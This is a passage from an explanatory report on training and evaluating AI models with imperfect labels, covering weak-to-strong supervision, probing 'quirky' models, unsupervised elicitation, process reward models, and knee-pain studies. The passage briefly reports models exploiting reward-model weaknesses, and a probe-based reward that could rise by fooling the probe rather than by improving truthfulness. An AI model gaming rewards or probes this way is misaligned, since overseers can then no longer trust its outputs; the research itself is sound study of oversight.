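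Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, the student predicts "true", and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training now pushes the student toward "true". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method depends on the student being right when the two disagree, and it helped much less when the supervisor's opinion was part of the question.

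Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. The student models had not been trained to predict a small model's errors, whereas language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. The audits described earlier support this warning, since networks learned people's real labelling mistakes more readily than artificial ones.

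### Where the student's advantage comes from

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive conditions under which a student can outperform its teacher. In one case, both are linear models fitted with a penalty on large weights. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits some of the random noise in its data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the teacher's penalty is already at or above the best value, the student never outperforms the teacher.

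In another case, the correct answer combines an easy part that is specific to the task with a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher learns only the easy part. A student that already knows the hard part from earlier training can learn the easy part from the teacher and keep the hard part. This case seems closer to a large language model learning from a small one, and it suggests that the student's earlier knowledge limits how far it can correct its teacher.

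Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether the student gains more from a supervisor unlike itself. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the comparison has to allow for chance. The measure they build on is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

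where two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they in fact agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by also comparing the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. The researchers didn't vary similarity on its own, so other differences between the tasks may contribute. Still, the result fits the idea that students learn more from supervisors with different strengths. The result is also a concern for the future, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

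Similar models also grade each other leniently. When Qwen2.5-72B judged written answers without an answer key, it marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could score exactly, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. When a model and its judge share a mistake, the judge will tend to mark it correct, much as shared mistakes tend to count as correct when the same experts label both the training set and the test set.

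### The truth, or what people would say

A student model that gives wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a weak supervisor's faulty labels made the correct answers easier to read from its internals. Across several language tasks, a probe trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model's internals, and a new probe trained the same way reached 78% after the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

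The hard part is finding those answers without already knowing them. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu set it out in 2021. Suppose developers train a probe to report whether a tooth is diseased, using labels from dentists. The probe could learn to read the network's own best estimate, or it could learn to read the network's prediction of what a dentist would say. The two give the same answer when dentists are right, but the prediction fits the labels better when dentists miss the disease.

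Discarding the doubtful cases leaves only labels that fit both probes equally well, and adding more labels of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the probes. A probe's output on the difficult teeth then depends on which signal is easier to find in the network, and the labels don't affect how easy each signal is to find.

### Models that are wrong only for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models in which researchers could tell the two signals apart. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another task, he says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero. Fine-tuning eight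 base models on 12 such tasks produced 96 "quirky" models.

Bob's errors are a small-scale example of shared errors, since he makes the same mistake on every question of the same kind. The models still contained information about the correct answers. A probe trained with correct answers scored 0.862 on questions with Bob's name and 0.867 on those with Alice's. This is the same kind of ranking score used for the bird concepts, so guessing would give 0.5.

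That comparison used correct answers for Bob's questions, which a real developer might not have. In a harder test, the probes learned only from Alice's easy questions and were then scored against the truth on Bob's hard ones. Probes trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

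Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. A developer who trained a probe only on Alice's questions wouldn't see the difference, because her answers are always true.

The experiment probably makes it easier for models to retain the truth than it would be in practice. The models had to keep answering Alice correctly, so training rewarded them for retaining knowledge that they didn't use in Bob's answers. Training only on Bob's answers would not do this. In most runs, the researchers also changed the models only slightly. When they let fine-tuning alter all the weights, the best method closed 69% of the gap, down from 76%.

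### Doing without labels

If human labels favour human mistakes, another option is to remove the labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label its own training examples by searching for a set of labels that fit together. Each possible set gets the score

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. If the claim that honesty is less harmful than lying is labeled true, the model will predict the same label for the claim that writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on its tests. Contradictions are simple inconsistencies, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one label at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise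 the score.

Fine-tuning on the resulting labels worked almost as well as fine-tuning on true ones. Accuracy was 77.0% compared with 78.1% on judging solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The method also helped on a task that people did poorly. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, five human labellers were right about 60% of the time and the model 79.7% of the time, judged by the gender the bloggers had reported.

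A third result is harder to interpret. The method scored 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. Each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. A model that had learned what people typically prefer would also beat one that had learned from individual labellers' mistakes.

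Wen and colleagues also compared their labels with equally accurate labels that had random errors. The random errors did more harm, which seems to contradict the results on weaker supervisors. The number of examples may explain the difference. Burns and colleagues trained on thousands, enough for random errors to average out, while this comparison put the examples in the model's prompt, which had room for only about 160 on one task. The method's own errors may also do less harm because the model would have made many of them anyway.

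The method can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with how the model judges poems.

A more dangerous failure occurs when a feature other than truth is prominent. Labels that track whether a claim sounds like expert opinion, for example, could also be easy to predict from one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use no labels, and methods that learn only from easy examples, on datasets built to cause such problems. Prominent features unrelated to truth harmed every method. Uneven numbers of true and false examples harmed some, and many were too confident on questions about values. Combining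 several predictors helped with some misleading features but didn't solve the problem. In real use there would be no true labels to check against, so people might not notice the failure.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical defence of preferring coherent answers. When correct labels are scarce, many rules will fit them, and a learner needs some way to choose. The paper shows that preferring coherent answers amounts to preferring those the pretrained model can describe most briefly. It argues that this is the best available preference because a pretrained model is the closest practical approximation to the process that generated the data. But people generated most of that data, and the model may be able to describe a misconception very briefly if it appears throughout their writing. The argument therefore gives little protection against errors that nearly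 everyone shares.

### Labels applied to the internals themselves

Training on wrong answers can leave correct information inside a model, where a probe or a new final layer can recover it. In the ImageNet experiment, this information was certain to survive because the researchers froze DINO's features and trained only a final classifier on AlexNet's labels. Replacing that classifier alone raised accuracy from 64.2% to 74.9%. Intermediate supervision applies labels to the internals themselves, so a mistaken label may overwrite the information that could have corrected it.

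In the earlier example, experts find 8 of 30 diseased teeth. A network might already have a unit that responds to 20 of the 30. If developers train only the final answer on the experts' labels, the network can keep that unit and learn separately which cases an expert would notice. It will report 8 diseased teeth, but someone who later obtains tissue samples can fit a new final layer and recover all 20. If developers instead train the unit itself to match the experts, it will respond to only 8. A strict bottleneck without leakage then loses the other 12, but with an auxiliary loss, other units may still detect them.

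This contrast is an inference from separate experiments. No study described here trained the same network on the same patterned mistakes, once at its output and once inside, and compared what information remained. The closest evidence comes from Park and colleagues' bird experiments, where random wrong species names did little damage but randomly flipped concept labels did a lot. But those errors had no pattern, and the researchers scored the model's predictions without checking whether information was lost elsewhere in the network.

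Using a probe's score as a reward falls between these two cases. Prasad and colleagues did this to reduce false claims, and the model made far fewer of them. But such a reward can rise either because the model becomes more truthful or because its internal activity changes so that the probe gives a high score to the same false claim.

A direct test would start with several copies of one pretrained network and a set of mistakes like Bob's. Researchers would train one copy's answers on the mistaken labels, train another copy's internal units on them, and use a probe's scores as a reward for a third. They could then train new probes on correct labels at every layer of each copy to measure how much information about the right answers remained. The networks should have no equivalent of Alice, so that nothing else in training preserves the right answer.

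## Process reward models trained on judgements of each step

The experiments so far used errors that researchers had planted. Process reward models learn from step labels that people meant to be correct, mostly on mathematics problems. A computer can check the final answers, so the test score doesn't depend on the labellers' judgement.

### From step labels to a choice of solution

Training starts with a generator, a language model that writes solutions with one step on each line. People label the steps, and developers train a second model, the scorer, to predict each label. Let y be 1 for a step that people marked correct and 0 for one they marked wrong, and let r be the scorer's probability that the step is correct. Training minimises the sum, over all the labelled steps, of

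−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a step that people marked correct, the loss is 0.11 if the scorer outputs r = 0.9 and 1.61 if it outputs r = 0.2. If people approve a certain kind of step 80% of the time, r = 0.8 gives the lowest average loss whether or not the step is valid, so the scorer is estimating how likely a labeller is to approve.

Given a new problem, the generator writes many solutions, the scorer rates every step, and the solution with the best overall score wins. Lightman and colleagues define that overall score as the probability that every step is correct, and they calculate it by multiplying the step scores. Suppose a shop takes 25% off an $80 jacket and then adds 10% tax. The scores here are invented:

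| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The discount is 25% of $80, or $20 | 0.99 | 25% off plus 10% tax makes 15% off | 0.20 |
| 2 | The reduced price is $60 | 0.97 | 15% of $80 is $12 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Tax adds $6, so the total is $66 | 0.98 | The total is $68 | 0.96 |
| Product | | 0.94 | | 0.18 |

Solution A scores much higher than B. But if the labellers had believed that percentages add up this way, the first step of B might have scored 0.95. B's product would then be 0.87, not far below A's.

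Multiplying the step scores also favours short solutions. Twenty steps that score 0.98 each give 0.67, while three steps that score 0.90 each give 0.73. Using the lowest step score instead would favour the twenty-step solution. The difference was small for Lightman and colleagues, who solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

### Two comparisons with outcome supervision

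*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school arithmetic problems. A model rewarded only for correct answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model that imitated human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's.

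The researchers also collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions and trained a scorer on them. When it chose among 96 solutions to each problem, 14.1% of the final answers were wrong, and 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers had a faulty step. A scorer trained only on final answers did almost as well, at 14.8% and 4.4%. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to the dataset. On simple arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of label give much the same information.

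The raters often disagreed, even about arithmetic at this level. For the model rewarded only for answers, at least one of two raters found a mistake in 31.7% of the solutions, but both found one in only 7.9%. The faulty-step rates above are averages across raters who followed instructions like those given to the step labellers, so unlike the final-answer rates, they partly measure agreement with those labellers.

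Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, competition problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used their scorer to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a standard collection, and 78.2% of the picks had the correct answer.

They also tested the scorer on questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, which the underlying model couldn't have seen in training. The step-trained scorer picked a correct answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The advantage over outcome training was 18 percentage points on calculus but only 4 on the competition problems.

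The scorers in that comparison learned from different solutions as well as different kinds of label. The outcome-trained scorer learned from about ten times as many solutions, sampled evenly, while the human labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier scorer had rated highly. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large scorer, instead of humans, labelled the steps. Several small scorers learned from the same set of solutions, some using these step labels and others using outcomes. The scorers trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

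They think scale explains the difference from the earlier study, because in their own data a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. The exam result is good evidence that the step labels contained information about mathematics, because a scorer that had learned only the labellers' habits would have had no advantage when a computer checked the answers.

### What a step label records

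Labelers for PRM800K marked a step positive if it was "correct and reasonable" and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. The labels therefore record people's opinions about how to solve a problem as well as whether each statement is true.

The third label, neutral, has two definitions. The one given earlier covers valid steps that are misleading or unhelpful. The labelling instructions define a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. They require a positive step to also make progress toward the solution, and they class every other step as negative. A valid but unhelpful suggestion could therefore be neutral under the first definition and negative under the second. This ambiguity had little effect on the results. Counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 77.4%, a difference of four problems.

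Labels that reward "reasonable" steps could teach a scorer to reject unusual methods. Lightman and colleagues give an example where this didn't happen. The generator solved one trigonometry problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, by applying several identities in an order that was far from obvious, and the scorer still ranked a correct solution first. But they chose the example to show the scorer at its best, so we can't infer much from it about how often the scorer ranks good but unusual solutions too low.

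Labellers stopped at the first negative step. This kept their workload down, because finding the first mistake takes about as much effort as deciding whether the whole solution is correct. It also made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler, since the only extra information was the location of the mistake. Uesato and colleagues had used a related rule, in which labellers marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the correct answer. The researchers then counted every earlier step as correct and every later one as incorrect.

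To check labellers' work, the OpenAI researchers decided which steps in a set of test solutions labellers could reasonably mark as wrong. Applicants had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 such questions, so someone who disagreed on seven could still pass. The researchers mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each later round of work, removed labellers whose quality fell too low, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

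This catches careless and confused labellers. It can't catch a mistake that the researchers make, and a labeller who knew better would lose marks for disagreeing. Labellers could also see the correct final answer to each problem, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. The researchers withheld worked solutions to avoid steering labellers toward one method.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

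The first-error rule suits models that rarely recover from a mistake. Newer reasoning models write much longer solutions and often go back to fix their mistakes. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three scorers recognise such solutions as correct. Every solution in the test had the right final answer, but some contained no mistakes and others contained a mistake that the model later corrected.

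| Scorer | Source of step labels | Accuracy, no mistakes | Accuracy, mistake then recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sampling, filtered by a model judge | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Automatic | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Sampling | 0.79 | 0.27 |

None of these scorers learned from human step labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the first and third got their labels, and *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Skywork's labels as automatic. Human labellers' mistakes therefore can't have caused the drops, but a convention that people chose can remain in use when machines do the labelling. Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first wrong one from their training data, on the grounds that later steps no longer mattered.

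Part of the drop also comes from a change in what counts as a correct solution. A perfect judge of steps would give the mistaken step a score near zero, and multiplying the scores would then bring the whole solution's score near zero. That rule suits a standard under which a good solution has no errors, but it no longer suits one that allows a solution to make an error and correct it.

Yang and colleagues replaced it with two rules. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. In the jacket problem, "15% of $80 is $12" would be wrong despite its correct arithmetic, because it depends on a false claim. If the next line applied the tax to $60 instead, that line would be correct.

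OpenAI's reasoning model o1 applied the new rules. Reviewers with university degrees accepted 96.3% of its judgements in the samples they checked, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o. The reviewers read each model's explanations while checking its judgements, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

The resulting scorer picked a correct solution from 64 candidates on 81.6% of MATH problems, compared with 71.2% for a scorer trained on the human labels in PRM800K. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the new scorer got 8 of 30 problems right and the human-trained scorer got 4. The human-trained scorer accepted too many incorrect steps. Only 64% of the steps it accepted were correct, compared with 85% for the new scorer. This comparison of steps is biased towards the new scorer, because o1 helped to label both its training data and the test.

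To test how much of the gain came from the new rules, Yang and colleagues retrained their scorer on the same solutions but discarded everything after the first error. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 79.2% to 78.0%, and it got one fewer AIME problem right. Adding more solutions to make up for the discarded steps fully restored the MATH score, so most of the ten-point gap must have another cause. The researchers point to the longer solutions in their data, which have more steps and more text in each step. The human labels seem to have become outdated mainly because people gave them to an older style of solution.

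### Labels from people, sampling and model judges

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by sampling. A language model continues the solution from a given step, usually about eight times. If any continuation reaches the correct final answer, the step counts as correct.

This measures whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is valid. Suppose a problem is so hard that the model finishes it only 10% of the time, even from a correct step. If a step is labelled "correct" when at least one of eight attempts succeeds, a correct step gets that label with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, and is labelled "wrong" the other 43% of the time. If the model also recovers from a certain kind of false step 10% of the time, those steps are labelled "correct" just as often, so the labels don't distinguish them from the correct steps.

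In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared labels derived from sampled continuations with the human labels in PRM800K. The two sets of labels matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. More samples and stronger models didn't solve the problem, since a stronger model is also better at recovering from a wrong step.

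Zhang and colleagues compared scorers trained on labels from three sources. One source was a large language model that read each step and decided whether it was correct. They used two tests. In ProcessBench, a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there isn't one. In the other test, it must pick the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error | Best of eight |
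|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampling | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, though it was the worst at picking answers by only a point. All three scorers did slightly worse at picking answers than choosing the most common answer, which scored 66.2%.

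The order reverses because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A scorer that rejects such a solution does better on the first test and may do worse on the second. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the human-trained scorer found the error 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.8% for a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd, an open set of sampled labels.

The results also depended on how difficult the problems were. On primary-school problems, training on sampled labels gave a higher score for finding errors than training on human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On two sets of olympiad-level problems, sampled labels gave scores below 20, while human labels gave 50.7 and 44.3. This fits the calculation above, because sampling works when the model can reliably finish a sound solution. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, so the human labels also helped on kinds of problem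 that the labellers had never seen. However, human experts marked the errors in ProcessBench, which may favour scorers trained on human labels.

Filtering improves machine labels a great deal. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where sampling and the model judge agreed on the location of the first error, about 40% of them. A scorer trained on 1.5 million solutions filtered this way reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best of eight, beating the human-trained scorer on both. It was trained on more than five times as much data, so this doesn't show that a filtered label is more useful than a human label.

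Xie and colleagues used a model judge to look for continuations that reached the right answer only by correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. They then retrained the scorer several times, replacing labels with the scorer's own scores wherever the two differed strongly. The scorer's result on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw sampled labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second. Like the error-finding software described earlier, this method misses mistakes that the scorer has already learned.

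Sun and colleagues used no step labels. They marked every step correct if the final answer was right, and wrong if it wasn't. Their scorer divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a third option called the buffer. For a step marked correct, training pushes the sum of "right" and "buffer" toward 1, so the scorer can put a doubtful step in the buffer instead of learning a bad label. To keep it from putting everything there, training ignores the buffer at random. The final step counts more than the others because its label is the most reliable. This scorer reached 53.0 on ProcessBench, close to the 56.5 from human labels. Its score didn't rise steadily with more data, falling from 49.1 with a fifth of the data to 41.7 with two fifths.

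### DeepSeek's objections and the evidence since

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason largely through rewards for correct final answers. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried process reward models without success, and gave three reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions.

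In a later version of the report, DeepSeek explains why it trained an early version of R1 without first having it imitate worked solutions. It suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. This hypothesis is about imitation, and DeepSeek didn't test it on step labels, but the same concern applies to them because a scorer that rewards the steps people find reasonable may discourage a method that nobody has thought of.

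*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports part of DeepSeek's case. The researchers trained a language model with rewards for correct answers and used step scores only on problems where all its attempts had failed. They compared several scorers, including one trained only on human labels from PRM800K and one trained on both human step labels and outcomes. The final column below is calculated from their results on the individual tests.

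| Training | Average of six tests | AIME | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.2% | 23.3% | 66.3% |
| Answer rewards only | 63.0% | 23.3% | 70.9% |
| Plus scorer trained on human step labels | 59.0% | 16.7% | 67.4% |
| Plus scorer trained on step labels and outcomes | 65.4% | 38.9% | 70.7% |

Adding the human-trained scorer erased the gain from answer rewards, and the model did worse on all six tests than with answer rewards alone. One likely reason is that PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so the scorer had no examples of what follows a mistake, yet it was used here to rate attempts that had all gone wrong. The combined scorer raised the average by 2.4 points over answer rewards alone, but the whole gain came from AIME, and the other five tests taken together showed practically no change.

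The combined scorer works differently from one that multiplies step scores. For each step, it estimates α, the chance that the step breaks a valid argument, and β, the chance that it repairs a broken one. If p is the probability that the argument was valid before the step, the new probability is

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

Suppose p is 0.95 and the next step has α = 0.8 and β = 0. The probability falls to 0.19. If the step after that has α = 0 and β = 0.9, it rises to 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.92. A solution that recovers from an error can therefore score well. The final probability depends on the estimates for every earlier step, so a label on the final answer also helps train those estimates.

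Gan and colleagues then trained this scorer on human step labels alone, on outcomes alone and on both. It scored 58.3, 56.2 and 65.8 respectively on ProcessBench, and 72.0%, 74.2% and 74.4% at choosing among finished solutions. Adding human labels to outcomes thus made the scorer much better at finding errors but barely better at picking right answers, much as Zhang and colleagues had found.

Step labels can also help outside mathematics. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia several times. A language model judged whether each step was logical and whether the retrieved text supported it. It kept labelling steps after an error, because a better search later on can make up for a bad one. The system gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% without the step scorer. This modest gain supports the use of step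 supervision, but it doesn't show that people need to provide the labels, since these came from a machine.

### Steps judged against medical guidelines

In medicine, a step can follow logically from the one before and still rest on a false belief about treatment. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by having a large language model label each step of a medical answer after reading the question, the correct answer, and passages retrieved from clinical guidelines and other medical literature. The scorer also reads such passages, both in training and in use. A solution's score is the lowest score given to any of its steps.

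They argue that sampling especially underrates early steps in a diagnosis, which may be sound even if the model later goes wrong. Their system averaged 73.5% on seven medical tests, compared with 71.1% for an earlier system that used sampled labels, although the two also differed in other ways.

A guideline is a better standard than one doctor's memory, but guidelines change. A labeller following the old stroke guidelines would have approved a step that prescribed compression stockings, which later failed in a trial. The answer key for an exam from the same period would probably have contained the same mistake, so the test score wouldn't have revealed it either.

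One advantage of this design is that developers can replace old guidelines without relabelling anything, since the scorer reads the guidelines each time it is used. But the scorer might still follow patterns it learned from the old labels instead of the new text. Researchers could test this by giving it guidelines with the recommendations reversed.

Doctors don't always agree on how to label a step. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, had language models plant errors in medical reasoning, such as a missing safety check or an invented test result, and asked 86 physicians to review the labels. On 5,763 steps that two physicians labelled independently, they agreed 84.7% of the time. If each step has one correct label, the earlier argument about disagreement implies that their average error rate is at least about 8%.

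The physicians' review still helped. In a matched comparison, training a scorer on reviewed rather than unreviewed labels raised the share of wrong steps it found by 6.55 percentage points and cut its false alarm rate on sound reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%. The test labels had gone through the same kind of review, so part of this gain may reflect closer agreement with the reviewers.

The way physicians' corrections were filtered matters more for shared errors. Zheng and colleagues accepted a correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 examples that failed this vote. The vote removes some physicians' slips, but it also removes cases where a physician is right and the models share a misconception, which is where a human expert has the most to add.

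### Why mathematics is a mild test

A scorer trained on mathematics problems once passed a solution with a subtle mistake. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task was to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, out of 30 possible exchanges, and answered 1/6. But once Alice has moved her ball, Bob has two balls of that colour, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

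A human labeller could easily miss this too. But Lightman and colleagues' labellers had the correct answer in front of them, so they would have known something was wrong and looked for it. In testing, a computer then checked the answers the scorer picked. For some problems, a proof checker can verify every step. So facts that don't depend on the labeller could expose a false belief about mathematics at several points.

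Labellers also seldom share a misconception about school mathematics. When one of Uesato and colleagues' two raters flagged a mistake, the other usually didn't, which suggests individual slips more than shared beliefs. Such slips average out over enough labels. Mistakes that both raters missed wouldn't appear in these figures, but checking against the correct answers would reveal many of them.

In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to find faulty steps in protocols for biology experiments. The scorer usually reads a protocol before anyone has run the experiment, so there is no outcome to check. The researchers treated published protocols as correct and altered steps in them to create faulty ones. Their scorer found 70% of the faulty steps, and 85% of the steps it flagged were faulty. If a published protocol contains a step that spoils the result but that biologists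 repeat out of habit, the scorer learns to approve that step, and the test counts the approval as correct.

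## Medical studies that compare expert grades with patients' outcomes

In medicine, a patient's outcome is often the nearest thing to a checkable answer. Patients can report how much their knees hurt, and records show how long patients lived after a diagnosis. These measures can also be wrong, but they don't come from the doctors who supplied the training labels, so they can reveal mistakes that doctors share. Knee x-rays give the clearest example, because researchers have trained similar networks on the same images and scored them against both radiologists' grades and patients' pain.

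The images come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79, most of whom had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. Participants had x-rays at regular visits and filled in a questionnaire about pain in each knee. Radiologists gave each knee a Kellgren-Lawrence grade and, for many knees, recorded 18 other features. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations (each one knee at one visit) from 4,172 people and set aside 1,295 of those people for testing. In 2021 a second team, which shared a member with Koh's, published a study with the same numbers of people and observations, in which a network learned to predict pain.

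### Grades that radiologists build from the same features

The bottleneck model described earlier predicted the grade slightly better than the standard network and needed far less data, but radiologists assign that grade from the same ten features. They judge the bone spurs and the joint space, then choose a grade. The bottleneck model follows the same steps and is trained with labels for the features, while the standard network has to learn the whole process from the grades alone.

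The bottleneck's advantage would probably appear even if the grading scale were useless. Suppose radiologists graded knees by the width of the kneecap and the brightness of the shinbone. A bottleneck trained on those two readings should need fewer x-rays than a standard network to predict the grade, but neither network would learn anything about arthritis.

Koh and colleagues also prepared the data to suit the grade. They dropped 8 of the 18 features, including cysts and calcium deposits, because at least 95% of the training x-rays showed no sign of them and keeping them made the grade predictions worse. A rare feature can still matter a great deal to the few patients who have it. The researchers also merged grades 0 and 1, because they had filled in missing feature readings with zeros, which left most knees at those two grades indistinguishable by their features. The missing concept labels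 therefore changed the grades the model was trained to predict.

Commercial software often has the same target. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* describes RBknee, a tool that outputs the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. A radiologist quoted there values such tools for reducing inconsistency between readers and hospitals. More consistent grades help anyone who needs the grade, but they can still miss the same causes of pain.

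*Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases* (2024) tested an approved grading tool on 8,273 patients for the kind of unevenness human readers show. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the tool and senior radiologists, and no age or sex bias. But it warns that uneven grading can raise a tool's score when the people who set the standard make the same mistakes.

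### The same knees, scored by pain

The pain questionnaire gives each knee a score from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. The second team trained its network to predict this score from the x-ray alone. On the test patients, the network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, while the grade explained 10%. The team estimated a separate pain level for each of the five grades, so the grade's lower figure does not come from assuming that pain rises in equal steps.

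The difference was much larger when the team looked at pain gaps between groups. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on average. Doctors had known for years that the gap remained when they compared knees with the same grade, and many attributed the rest to causes outside the knee, such as stress. The team tested this by fitting

pain score = a + b × group + c × severity

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The number b is the gap between patients whose knees look equally severe. If severity means the radiologist's grade, b is 9.7 points, so the grade accounts for about 9% of the original gap. If severity means the network's prediction, b is 6.1 points, and the network accounts for 43%. The team repeated the calculation for patients with household incomes below $50,000 and for those who hadn't graduated from college.

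| Comparison | Gap in pain score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The 95% confidence interval for the network's share of the racial gap is 33% to 56%, and for the grade's share it is 3% to 16%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that the scale was developed decades ago in white British populations, and its developers could only choose features that mattered in the patients they saw.

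The result also depended on which patients were in the training data. The team retrained the network after removing every Black patient from the training set, then trained five others on sets of the same size that still included Black patients. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for the other five. Removing lower-income or less-educated patients had a similar effect. So replacing the doctor's opinion with the patient's own report still helped when the training patients were unrepresentative, but much less.

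### Known features, measured better or worse

A network could beat the grade without finding anything new, for example by giving more weight to bone spurs and less to joint narrowing. To check, the team tried to reconstruct the network's score from the radiologists' grade and the 18 features they had recorded. These explained 73% of the variation in the score. After the team controlled for them, the network predicted pain equally well (its coefficient in the pain equation was 0.94 before and 0.95 after), so the remaining variation wasn't just noise.

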